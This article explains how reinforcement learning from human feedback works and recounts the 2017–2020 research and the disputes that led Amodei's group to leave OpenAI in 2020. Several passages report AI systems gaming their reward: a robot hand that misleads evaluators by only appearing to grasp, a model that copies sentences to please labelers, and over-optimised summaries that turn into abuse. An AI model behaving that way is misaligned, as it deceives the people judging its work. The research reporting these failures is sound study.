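# Why the Creators of RLHF Left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, and What They Did Next

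## Human-feedback research at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020, and the people who did it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare the outputs, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and researchers then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, developed the method for modern neural networks between 2017 and 2020, at first with DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. It later became a standard step in turning language models into assistants such as ChatGPT.

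Several of the people behind OpenAI's human-feedback research left the company in December 2020 and January 2021. Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, and Tom Brown, first author of the paper on the language model GPT-3, helped to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Paul Christiano, who led the human-feedback team, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Other colleagues stayed at OpenAI. The research the group had done together shows what they agreed on before some of them left.

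Three papers cover most of this history. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and video-game-playing agents using human comparisons of their behaviour. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language models, with mixed results. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues made it work well on one task, summarising Reddit posts.

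### How the method works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number as its reward and adjusts itself to get a higher reward. In a video game, the score can serve as that reward. No such score exists for writing a good summary, and a program trained on a crude substitute tends to raise the number without doing the task well. RLHF bases the reward on people's judgments of the program's output.

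RLHF starts with a person comparing two outputs and picking the better one. Scores out of ten would in principle carry more information, and Ziegler and colleagues tried them in an early version. But good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model changed.

The reward model turns these choices into scores. It gives every output a number r, and the gap between two numbers is a forecast of what a person will choose:

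P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, and Elo chess ratings work in much the same way. Suppose the reward model scores answer a at 2 and answer b at 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose answer a about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

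Training then penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks a and 1.31 if they pick b, and the larger penalty leads to a larger correction to the two scores. After thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score outputs that no human has seen, so people don't have to judge every output.

In the last step the original model (the "policy", in the field's vocabulary) produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The language-model papers add a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

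R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π₀(y|x) the probability under the original model. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If training has made an answer 20 times more likely, the logarithm is about 3, and at β = 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs, the penalty lowers the answer's score by 0.15. The average of the logarithm over the answers of the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

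The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on text like its training data. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it in an experiment that asked for cheerful story continuations, the model produced strings like "easily easily easily". They also give a formula for the best policy under the penalty, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r/β). If the original model found the two earlier answers, with rewards 2 and 1, equally likely, then at β = 1 the ideal trained model produces the higher-reward answer 73 percent of the time, which is also the share of people who prefer it. At β = 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. Real training stops short of this optimum, but the arithmetic shows how heavily the result depends on the reward model being right when β is small.

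*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes RLHF as "a complex and often unstable procedure" and offers a replacement that learns from human comparisons without reinforcement learning.

### From backflips to summaries

Christiano and his co-authors built on earlier research into learning a goal from human preferences. They cite papers on the idea going back to 2011, and they say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014. Their contribution was to scale the approach up to deep reinforcement learning. A deep reinforcement learning system may need thousands of hours of experience, more than people can grade, so the open question in 2017 was whether one could learn from a practical amount of human judgement.

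Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. Each judgement took three to five seconds. They trained the reward model alongside the agent, so new comparisons covered what the agent was currently doing. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

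Training went less smoothly on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons for each. The agent beat conventional training at the driving game Enduro because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. It never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game confused the people judging them. Each result with real human feedback comes from a single training run, so small differences between the curves are weak evidence.

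The best-known result was a backflip, which a simulated one-legged robot learned from about 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. The paper estimates that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

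DeepMind and OpenAI both presented the work as safety research. In DeepMind's account, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) warned that getting a goal "even a bit wrong" could lead to dangerous behaviour, and they saw value in letting a person catch undesired behaviour during training. OpenAI said that removing the need for hand-written goals was a step towards safe AI.

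They also published their failures. When the researchers stopped collecting feedback early, an agent playing Pong learned to knock the ball back and forth forever instead of trying to win. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More feedback helps with the Pong problem, but it does not obviously help with the robot, because the hand's position misled the person giving the feedback. The researchers patched that case by adding visual cues for depth. Christiano went on to study the general version of the problem at ARC.

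The research next moved to language, which was needed for scalable oversight, meaning supervision of AI on tasks whose results people cannot easily judge unaided. Christiano, Amodei and Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's language team for this work, had proposed schemes for such oversight. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of AI assistants that take on parts of it. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Both require people and machines to exchange arguments in words. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the motive as moving safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans".

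Ziegler and colleagues took a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and had labelers from Scale AI choose the best of four outputs. Training the model to write in a particular style took only 5,000 comparisons. Labelers then preferred its cheerful continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time, and its vivid descriptions 86 percent of the time.

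After training on 60,000 comparisons, the model wrote summaries that labelers preferred to human-written ones 96 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 percent for news articles. The researchers rightly took this as a bad sign, because the model had learned to copy. It took 71 percent of the sentences in its Reddit summaries, and 98 percent in its news summaries, straight from the source. Labelers liked the first three sentences of the source even better than the model's summaries.

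One explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers had told the labelers to penalize errors but had not told them to penalize copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying model was accurate in 26 of one kind and 29 of the other. But labelers could also work faster by checking for copied text, and the data suggest that they had not learned what the researchers meant by quality. The researchers agreed with one another on the best of four options about 60 percent of the time, but with the hired labelers only 38 to 46 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25 percent. The reward model had therefore learned from labelers who either had different preferences from the researchers or judged in a hurry.

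The same paper describes an accident that has become a standard anecdote in the field. During a training run while the authors were asleep, a bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English but was trained to get the lowest possible human ratings. Because the instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon produced nothing else.

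Irving left for DeepMind later in 2019 and Christiano took over the team, which put most of its effort into the labelers. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour, answered their questions in a shared chat room and held video calls with some of them about disagreements. The researchers also began collecting comparisons in large batches instead of continuously during training, which made quality easier to check. By the end, labelers agreed with researchers about which of two summaries was better 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent among the researchers themselves, a difference within the margin of error.

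Stiennon and colleagues got much stronger results with 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They report that people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model about ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback reached about 70 percent, or 65 after a correction for its longer summaries. It also wrote good summaries of news articles, though all its feedback was on summaries of Reddit posts, mostly about relationships.

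Labelers spent thousands of hours giving the feedback, and the team could not also pay them to spend as long writing high-quality summaries for the rival model to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that training on feedback beats imitating whatever summaries Reddit users happened to write, but not that it beats imitating good ones.

In the paper's most telling experiment for alignment, the researchers deliberately over-optimised models against an early version of the reward model. They trained a series of models with weaker and weaker drift penalties. Summary quality rose at first, then fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. One heavily optimised summary of a 28-year-old's question about taking up gymnastics was a string of misspelt abuse.

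In the short term, the authors wanted to test whether feedback could improve models at useful tasks. They expected more capable systems to make mistakes that were more serious and harder to spot, and in the long term they wanted to extend the method to tasks "where humans can't easily evaluate the quality of model outputs". They also warned that the same technique could train a model to manipulate people.

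By September 2020, the people who would leave OpenAI and many who would stay had put their names to the same research programme, which was to get human feedback working on language models and then find ways to help the humans judge. This is evidence against a simple split between leavers who believed in human feedback and colleagues who did not. They could still have disagreed about priorities, since the results interested people who wanted products as much as those who wanted safety. Some of the team later built InstructGPT, a model trained to follow users' instructions, and Christiano has since had to defend the research against the criticism that it sped up commercial AI.

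### The authors and where they went

The three papers have fourteen authors between them. In the table, "probable" marks an entry inferred from the affiliation on the person's papers from 2021 or 2022.

| Author | Papers | Employer when the papers appeared | Employer at the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 2017, 2019, 2020 | OpenAI | Alignment Research Center |
| Dario Amodei | 2017, 2019, 2020 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
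| Tom Brown | 2017, 2019 | Google Brain (2017, for work done at OpenAI); OpenAI (2019) | Anthropic |
| Jan Leike | 2017 | DeepMind | OpenAI |
| Miljan Martic | 2017 | DeepMind | DeepMind (probable) |
| Shane Legg | 2017 | DeepMind | DeepMind |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2019 | OpenAI | DeepMind |
| Daniel Ziegler | 2019, 2020 | OpenAI | Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit (probable) |
| Nisan Stiennon | 2019, 2020 | OpenAI | Not confirmed |
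| Jeff Wu | 2019, 2020 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Alec Radford | 2019, 2020 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Long Ouyang | 2020 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Ryan Lowe | 2020 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Chelsea Voss | 2020 | OpenAI | OpenAI (probable) |

In the conference proceedings version of their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues list Brown at Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory at the time, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI. He was back at OpenAI by the 2019 paper.

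Three of the six people who wrote "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) worked at DeepMind, so OpenAI cannot claim to have invented even the modern form of the method alone. Irving left OpenAI in 2019. Of the other ten people who wrote the later papers, Amodei, Brown and Christiano left in the winter of 2020 to 2021, and five, counting Voss, were still there a year later. Leike, one of the DeepMind researchers on the 2017 paper, joined OpenAI in January 2021.

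Only two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Brown, co-wrote any of the papers in the table, so the common shorthand that "the RLHF team" left to found Anthropic is inaccurate. The other founders include Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Clark commented on drafts of the 2017 paper, and Kaplan on drafts of the 2019 one. Dario Amodei, Brown, Clark, Kaplan and McCandlish all co-wrote the 2020 paper on GPT-3. If one project united the founders, it was building large language models, though a few of them had also worked on human feedback.

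### OpenAI in 2020

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up OpenAI LP, a company controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money from investors. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in the company, and only members without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

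Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and announced in May 2020 that it had built a supercomputer exclusively for the company, according to TechTalks. OpenAI released its first commercial product on June 11, 2020, according to *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020). The product was an API that let outside developers pay to use GPT-3 without getting a copy of it. OpenAI justified selling products as one way to get enough funding for its mission. In September, OpenAI (2020) announced that it would license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products.

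### Four kinds of reason for leaving

People who leave an organisation over "safety" or "direction" may mean quite different things, and it helps to separate four of them.

A person's technical agenda is the research they think most worth doing and the methods they would use for it. If someone left OpenAI over their technical agenda, they should be able to name work that OpenAI would not support, or would support too little, and should then go and do it. What they publish in the first year or two after leaving is good evidence because it is hard to fake. Someone who continues much the same experiments elsewhere probably left for another reason, though a dispute over how much staff and computing power the work deserved could lead to the same publications.

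Governance means the rules on who decides about releases, money and control, and who can overrule them. Complaints about the profit cap, the board's powers or the terms of the Microsoft deal would be evidence that governance was a reason for leaving, especially if they appear in documents from the time. Starting a new organisation with noticeably different rules would also be evidence, but weaker than it seems, since founders choose a legal structure for many reasons, such as what their investors will accept.

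Safety culture is how seriously an organisation takes risk in its daily decisions, whatever its formal rules say. Evidence about it would come from specific episodes, such as a release that went ahead over objections or a test that somebody skipped to meet a deadline. General statements that a company "prioritised products" are much weaker evidence, because nearly everyone who leaves a growing company could make them.

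Personal trust means that colleagues believe what their leaders say and expect them to keep their word. It is the hardest to document because people seldom accuse a former boss of dishonesty in public, and when they do, it is often years later, after the two have become rivals. Private messages, sworn testimony and accounts from people with nothing at stake would be stronger evidence. When close colleagues leave together, it may suggest that they distrusted their leaders, but people who trust each other also leave together to pursue a shared research plan.

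The same event can fit several of these categories. A researcher might have objected to the GPT-3 API because it drew staff away from research, because the wrong people had approved it, because the safety checks were inadequate, or because a leader had promised something else. A rough test is to ask what would have kept the person at OpenAI. More computing power for their project would satisfy someone with a technical complaint, and a stronger board might satisfy someone worried about governance. Neither would do much to keep someone who no longer believed what the chief executive told them.

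## How Dario Amodei's group came to leave in December 2020

Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI for about four and a half years and thought about leaving at least twice before he did. The quarrels behind his departure took place in private meetings, emails and chat channels. Outsiders know about them mainly from four pieces of journalism published in 2025 and 2026.

Karen Hao, in the *Gods and Demons* chapter of *Empire of AI* (2025), reads the split as a disagreement over how seriously to take the chance that AI could devastate civilisation. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal gave a more personal version in a March 2026 article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, most of whom they don't name. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long New Yorker profile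 of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes many passages from the profile. Farrow and Marantz had access to Amodei's private papers, more than 200 pages of them according to the newsletter article *The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself* (2026).

Kevin Roose published a later account in the Atlantic in September 2026, after interviewing more than 150 people and obtaining internal emails and chat logs. Long Yue's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* and QbitAI's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026) summarize his article in Chinese. The summaries disagree in places, so details found in only one are less certain.

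These four sources are not independent, because much of the detail comes from Amodei's own notes and emails, or from people who later left with him. Long reports that Amodei began to write down the occasions on which he thought Altman had misled him. Notes made at the time are better evidence than memories from 2026, when the two men run rival companies, but someone who keeps such a list has already partly made up his mind about his boss.

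### Layoffs and the "countries plan"

Hagey and Jin trace the bad feeling to early 2016, before Amodei joined OpenAI. He shared a group house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who had founded a philanthropy and took the dangers of AI seriously. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders and now its president, often visited. Brockman argued that people building AI ought to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to publicize the boldest predictions, and Amodei thought the government should hear first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. Brockman concluded that the two men did not want the public to know. Years later he saw the exchange as an early sign of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

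Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016 and worked late into the night with Brockman, training AI agents to play video games. Elon Musk, OpenAI's main funder at the time, asked Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, for a spreadsheet of every employee's important contributions. OpenAI then laid off between 10 and 20 percent of its 60 staff in 2017, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei watched his colleagues go one by one and thought the layoffs were needlessly cruel.

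The countries plan came that autumn and grew out of a suggestion from an ethics and policy adviser Amodei had hired. The adviser told the leadership that OpenAI could help AI companies coordinate with each other and eventually with the US government. The long-term hope was some form of international coordination on advanced AI. According to Hagey and Jin, Brockman saw a way to raise money by selling governments artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. When Amodei asked which governments, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China, so as not to upset the world order. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting.

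Several people have described the plan, some on the record. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director and later a founder of Anthropic, told Farrow and Marantz that Brockman's goal was "basically, a prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation would have to fund OpenAI because it would be dangerous not to. Page Hedley, a policy adviser at the company, was aghast at the idea of selling Vladimir Putin what might be the most destructive technology ever invented. Executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor.

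Roose spoke to five people who knew of the plan, and Long gives the reasoning he found in its favor. Brockman and Sutskever expected governments to take AGI away from private companies eventually because of its importance for national security. If OpenAI was going to lose AGI anyway, it might as well sell early and use the money for development. This argument is more serious than the plan's critics tend to allow, but it does not answer the worry about an arms race.

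Amodei set out that worry in a December 2017 email to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives. He wrote that the plan would intensify an arms race, could lead to human-rights atrocities and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. He raised these objections before he had a rival company to promote.

OpenAI told the Atlantic that it briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but never considered selling AGI to any country. Brockman says he was not serious. But Farrow and Marantz, citing documents from the time and several people involved, report that executives seemed to grow more excited about the idea as they discussed it. Perhaps the disagreement is partly over the word "selling". In QbitAI's version of Roose, the executives began with an international consortium that would share the benefits and risks, then moved on to having countries compete for priority access. OpenAI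 could truthfully say that this was not a sale, but Amodei's objections would still apply.

The accounts also differ on how the plan ended. Farrow and Marantz report that OpenAI abandoned it after several employees talked about quitting. According to both Chinese summaries, it lapsed once Microsoft became involved, which would have been much later. Hedley believed that Altman always cared more about losing staff than about the danger of a war between great powers. If Hedley was right, Amodei saw early on how much employees could achieve by threatening to leave.

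### Who would lead, and who would build GPT

Musk left OpenAI in early 2018, and Altman took over the leadership. Hagey and Jin report that Altman and Amodei met and agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever after the layoffs. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman agreed. Later, when the executives met to discuss reporting lines, Amodei learned from Brockman that Altman had also promised Brockman and Sutskever that they could fire him as leader if he did the job badly.

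Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all confirmed to Farrow and Marantz that they had a pact of this kind, but accounts of it differ. According to the New Yorker, it was a secret deal in which Altman got the title of chief executive and in exchange agreed to resign if the other two thought it necessary. Altman disputes this and says he took the job only because others asked him to. Brockman says that Altman made the offer unprompted, that he and Sutskever objected, and that it was "purely altruistic". The board was unhappy when it eventually learned that its chief executive had in effect appointed a second board.

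The evidence for Altman's promise to Amodei is weaker, because it comes from Hagey and Jin's unnamed sources. The two promises also don't flatly contradict each other, since people who can remove a chief executive don't necessarily run the company. But Amodei understandably felt cheated. He had asked for a limit on Brockman's and Sutskever's power, and Altman had given them the power to remove Altman himself without telling Amodei.

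The next fight was about the language models. Alec Radford had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and Daniela Amodei, whom Brockman had recruited to OpenAI, was leading the project with him. Brockman wanted to take part. Dario Amodei, by then research director, wanted him kept out entirely. Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied for him, and Daniela offered to step down as head of the project rather than let him in. At a staff meeting, Dario then gave his reasons for excluding Brockman, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified that his preferences were being used in a fight between executives. Altman and Brockman gave way.

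In Hagey and Jin's account, it's hard to find a safety issue in this episode. Everyone wanted to build the models, and they quarreled over who got to do it. Several disputes over credit also had no obvious connection to safety. Amodei complained that Altman underplayed his role, and was annoyed that Brockman had discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast, since Amodei had contributed more to it. In 2018 Brockman asked Amodei to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei got angry when he learned that the slides were for a meeting with Barack Obama that nobody had told him about.

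Altman tried to settle matters in 2019 by making Amodei vice president of research. In an email to the board that November, he wrote that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. He added that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". The email is one of the few documents from Altman's side of the story, and it suggests that others at OpenAI had complaints about Amodei well before he left.

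### The Microsoft deal

In its charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. People at the company called this the merge-and-assist clause. The clause was meaningful only if OpenAI remained free to act on it, most likely through a merger or takeover.

The clause became an issue in 2019, while Altman was negotiating Microsoft's investment. Farrow and Marantz report that Amodei gave him a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the clause at the top, and that Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that it now included a provision letting Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. When he confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud, then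 had another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there.

Roose's account differs, and so do the two summaries of it. In Long's summary, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft would not accept the condition, and Amodei believed that Altman had given in to get the deal done, or had never raised the matter, and had then lied to him. In QbitAI's summary, Altman agreed to deal with the condition, then left it out of the contract and let Amodei think he had discussed it with Microsoft. These could be different stages of one long argument. But the difference matters a good deal for the charge of dishonesty, because saying openly that Microsoft refused is quite different from denying what is written in the contract.

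Altman says he does not remember the dispute. He may have forgotten it, though most people would remember a colleague reading a contract aloud to prove them wrong. The contract could show whether Microsoft had the power to block a merger, but not what Altman told Amodei about it. Hao, who wrote before the other accounts appeared, also lists Altman's lack of transparency about the Microsoft deal among Amodei's main grievances, so at least that complaint did not originate with the New Yorker.

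The board had a related argument when OpenAI created its capped-profit company. Karnofsky, a board member who had by then married Daniela Amodei, objected that the deal badly undervalued the nonprofit that was to own the company. According to Farrow and Marantz, notes from the time show that he voted against the deal. A lawyer for the board warned that a dissenting vote might prompt questions about whether the new structure was legitimate, and the minutes record an abstention, apparently without Karnofsky's consent. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining, and it gave the reporters the minutes, but the minutes are weak evidence because their accuracy is in dispute.

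By 2019 Amodei had become pessimistic. QbitAI describes an email in which he told colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure could override it. He considered moving to DeepMind.

### Accusations, reviews and customer lists

A few months after his email to the board, Altman called Dario and Daniela Amodei into a conference room and accused them of plotting against him. Hagey and Jin report that he accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. The Amodeis denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another senior executive, so Daniela fetched her, and the executive said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began to shout.

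Dario Amodei's notes, as Farrow and Marantz quote them, describe much the same scene, except that Altman accuses him and Daniela of planning a coup. According to a person who heard about the meeting afterwards, it ended with Altman saying "I didn't even say that" and Daniela answering "You just said that." Altman told the reporters that this was not quite how he remembered it and that he had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior".

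The accusation may have had some basis. Hao reports elsewhere in *Empire of AI* that several of the people who later left, including Dario Amodei, did talk to individual board members about Altman's behaviour, though she gives no date that would place those conversations before the confrontation. Altman also had some reason to wonder what the board was hearing, because his critics shared a household with a board member. But this does not excuse him for naming a source who contradicted him minutes later.

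By March 2020 the executives were getting on so badly that Altman asked them to write reviews of each other. Brockman wrote a long one of Daniela Amodei, accusing her of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. He first showed it to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". Daniela replied point by point, and the row became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review. Hagey and Jin do not report which processes he meant. If they included safety reviews, he and Daniela may have been disagreeing about whether that work was obstruction or care.

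The last disputes, in 2020, concerned outside customers' access to GPT-3. During the private test, Amodei asked Altman which customers were approved to use the model, and Altman sent him a list. Amodei later found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. According to QbitAI, Amodei was worried about misuse and suspected that the leadership had bypassed the approval process for commercial reasons. The evidence for that suspicion is thin, because companies often keep more than one version of a list and neither Chinese summary includes an explanation from Altman. Still, someone who already believed that Altman lied would have seen the longer list as another example.

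Altman also met the rapper Kanye West in 2020 and proposed letting him try GPT-3. West had recently posted a video that seemed to show him urinating on a Grammy award, and Clark stopped the idea. The cautious side got its way without much trouble, so it had some power over access to the model.

Some colleagues came to resent the methods of the Amodeis' circle, nicknamed "the pandas". The group held its own meetings and had private Slack channels full of safety jargon that others could not follow. According to Long, a former colleague told Roose that Amodei would declare that OpenAI had to do something because it was morally right, and that "because safety" was a shortcut to winning any argument. This infuriated people on other teams. According to QbitAI's summary, the leadership came to suspect that he was using safety to gain control over decisions. Amodei believed that the leadership would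 overturn any safety measure that got in the way of business.

The colleagues had a point. Anyone who opposes a proposal made in the name of safety can look indifferent to catastrophe, and the quarrel over the language project shows that Amodei could fight for control when safety had little to do with it. But the complaint is weaker against his other objections. OpenAI itself had written and published the merge-and-assist clause, and people outside any clique could also dislike the countries plan. A person who talked to Amodei at the time explained his temper differently, telling Roose that Altman would do something crazy within 24 hours unless Amodei threw a fit.

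### Were any of the disputes about research?

The table sorts the disputes by which of the four kinds of reason for leaving fits best, with a second kind where one applies.

| Dispute | Best fit | Second fit |
|---|---|---|
| Countries plan, 2017 | Governance | Safety culture |
| Promises about who would lead, 2018 | Personal trust | Governance |
| Brockman and the language project | Personal trust | Governance |
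| Credit and promotion, 2018 to 2019 | Personal trust | Technical agenda, weakly |
| Merge-and-assist clause, 2019 | Governance | Personal trust |
| Accusation of plotting, winter of 2019 to 2020 | Personal trust | Governance |
| Peer reviews, March 2020 | Personal trust | Governance |
| GPT-3 customer lists, 2020 | Safety culture | Personal trust |

"Personal trust" is a generous label for some of these arguments. The ones about Obama and the podcast were rivalry over status, which none of the four kinds really covers.

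None of the disputes concerned RLHF itself. Hao describes it as one of several projects, along with scaling laws and code generation, that began as safety work and later brought OpenAI commercial success. She writes that many people who feared an AI catastrophe came to feel that Altman was co-opting their work, which is a complaint about how the company used the research.

Amodei was ahead of his bosses on the biggest research question of the time, whether to build much larger language models. Long describes a 26-page internal essay from 2017, "Big Blob of Compute", in which Amodei argued that machine intelligence is essentially a matter of scale. Hao reports that he later insisted on training GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of Microsoft's new supercomputer at once, when researchers had previously considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Some colleagues wanted to scale more gradually, but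 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed Amodei. He planned to scale as fast as possible and then delay the model's release to give OpenAI time to make it safe.

So Amodei and Altman agreed about training GPT-3 but disagreed about what to do after that. The only sign that they quarreled over research directions is Altman's email about projects that Amodei "doesn't believe in." Altman didn't name the projects, and it is hard to see what Amodei was losing, since OpenAI was using its best hardware for the project he did believe in.

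Hao suggests how the complaints about safety and about trust could be one complaint. In her account, Altman got people's agreement by telling them what they wanted to hear, and they found out too late that he had misled them. Many employees would put up with that as normal for a Silicon Valley executive, but Amodei thought OpenAI might build something capable of destroying civilisation, so he saw the same habits as a danger to everyone. Farrow and Marantz quote him as writing, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." If that was his view, no change in the release process would have satisfied him for long while Altman remained in charge.

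### The exit

It is unclear who first thought of starting a new company. According to both summaries of Roose, Jared Kaplan, a physicist who led OpenAI's research on scaling laws, suggested it in 2019, when Amodei was considering DeepMind. Hao writes that Amodei raised it with Kaplan, an old friend who worked at OpenAI part-time. Amodei and Kaplan may remember a conversation differently.

Kaplan's research helps to explain the timing. Scaling laws describe how a language model improves with more data, parameters and computing power, and they implied that the cost of training a leading model would keep rising. One of those who left told Hao that if the group waited too long, they would no longer be able to afford to compete. This is the clearest case of a technical idea influencing the split, although it influenced when they left more than why.

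Towards the end of 2020, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. According to Hagey and Jin, Amodei said he would only accept reporting directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Roose reports that he also wanted the safety team to be able to veto new product releases, a condition both Chinese summaries include. QbitAI specifies that this meant the team under Amodei. OpenAI refused.

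All of these demands concern power or people. None of the accounts mentions Amodei asking for more computing resources or for freedom to pursue a line of research. Reporting to the board would have meant he no longer answered to Altman, and a veto would have let him stop OpenAI from releasing a product that Altman wanted to sell. A less suspicious chief executive might also have refused, because the company had just begun to depend on selling access to its models. Giving the same veto to an outside safety committee would have made it harder to accuse Amodei of wanting the power for himself.

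According to Long, Amodei expected Altman to reject the demands and hoped to push him into a compromise. The group meanwhile had a secret Slack channel called "BATNA", a business-school term for the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. QbitAI reports that they used it to discuss which researchers to take with them, where to find money and how many chips they would need. The demands are therefore good evidence of what Amodei was unhappy about, but not of what he would have settled for.

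In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. A market company, such as OpenAI, expects to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company would do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities that AGI brings. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. Hagey and Jin, who describe the memo, don't report whether the percentages refer to staff, spending or something looser. The memo comes closest to a research agenda among the papers from his departure. He wanted a company that did more safety research than OpenAI, but the memo as they describe it doesn't propose any method that OpenAI had rejected.

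Daniela Amodei led the negotiations over what some of those involved called "The Divorce". According to Long, the leavers had a few weeks to recruit people from OpenAI, and in return they promised not to poach anyone for a year afterwards. Long also reports that they could take some internal research documents and that each side agreed not to disparage the other in public. QbitAI confirms the hiring window and the one-year limit but mentions the documents only as a subject of the talks. If the group did take the documents, that would be a simple explanation for any similarity between Anthropic's first projects and OpenAI's.

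Altman opened a company-wide video meeting in December 2020 with research news, as usual, then handed over to Amodei, who said he and six others were resigning to start an AI organisation focused on safety. People filled the chat with shocked emojis and asked who would train GPT-4 and who their new manager would be. Clark typed "I love you all". Moments later OpenAI removed all seven from the meeting, cut off their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops remotely. The group held its first meeting as a new company a few hours later, without chips, data or a settled name. They had wanted to call it Sparrow Systems, but somebody else owned the web address.

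The parting was polite in public. OpenAI's announcement at the end of December said Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably focus more on research and less on products. Altman thanked him and said he looked forward to working together for years to come.

### Who left, and when

Roose counts seven people at the December meeting, while Hagey and Jin write that the two Amodeis and "nearly a dozen other employees" had left within weeks of the memo. The seven were the founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Clark, Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Both accounts can be right if the others followed during the hiring window.

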